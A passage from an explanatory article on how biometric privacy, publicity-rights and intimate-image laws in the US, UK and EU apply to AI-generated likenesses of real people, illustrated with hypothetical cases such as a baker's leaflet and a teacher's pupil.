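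Biometric rules are often stricter, but they apply more to face matching than to image generation. Under the GDPR, a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it with technical means that allow unique identification, such as computing a face embedding. Companies then generally need explicit consent or another narrow exception. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a written release before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and it lets people sue for $1,000 or $5,000. The Illinois law excludes photographs themselves. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the web.

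A developer that trains on millions of portraits may face fewer biometric rules than one that stores face embeddings to stop the model from reproducing those portraits. OpenAI's usage policies bar its customers from building "facial recognition databases without data subject consent". Storing embeddings only of people who consent avoids most of these problems. Generators such as Arc2Face also compute an embedding from each uploaded face, so a company offering one in Illinois might need a release from the person in the photograph, not just from the user.

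### Advertising and publicity rights

US publicity law began with a private person's lawsuit. Abigail Roberson found her portrait on 25,000 posters for Franklin Mills flour, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining right of publicity*. New York's highest court ruled against her in 1902. After a public backlash, the state passed a law in 1903 that bars using a living person's name or picture in advertising or trade without written consent.

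The woman on the baker's leaflet is in nearly the same position. She would have a plausible claim in New York, where the law requires knowing use only for punitive damages. California's statute covers only knowing use, so the baker would have a good defence there. Where that statute applies, a person can recover at least $750 even without proving a larger loss, which helps people whose likeness has no market value. In either state, she would first have to recognize herself on the leaflet.

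Publicity rights do little for the teacher, because her pupil isn't selling anything. Protection also varies by state, and Rijo cites a study that found 35 states recognized the right by 2020. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act goes further and allows claims against people who distribute technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorization. The act might cover someone who shares a model tuned on the former coworker's face, but probably not someone who distributes a general image generator, which has other purposes.

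More states are adopting civil and criminal penalties for AI content that replicates a person's identity, according to *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 post from the law firm Wiley. These laws differ in what they cover, so a person's protection can depend on where they live.

### Intimate images and realistic imitations

The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The law covers AI-made images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. When the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, among other conditions. Websites and apps that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

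The act protects private people as fully as it protects celebrities. But it applies only to publishing an image or threatening to publish one, so someone who makes a sexual picture of a former coworker and keeps it to himself commits no crime under it. A victim also has to find an image before she can ask a website to remove it.

England and Wales have gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which makes it an offence to create an intimate fake of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. Lawmakers there have in effect adopted Kirkpatrick's position on private deepfakes, although one can support the offence simply because such pictures tend to spread.

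The European Union has acted against both the publication and the generation of sexual fakes. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalize making and then publicly sharing sexual fakes that are likely to cause serious harm. A ban on "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. Because it targets the tools, it can apply before a picture circulates, but it can do little about copies of open models already on people's computers.

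The Danish government's 2025 proposal would amend copyright law to bar anyone from publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice, sexual or not, without consent. It would protect everyone, not just performers, for 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. Under such a rule, the teacher wouldn't have to prove damage to her reputation to object if her pupil posted a realistic picture of her in a prison cell, or even at the barbecue. In most of the United States, she would have to rely on defamation or harassment law, which may cover the prison cell picture but is unlikely to cover the barbecue one.
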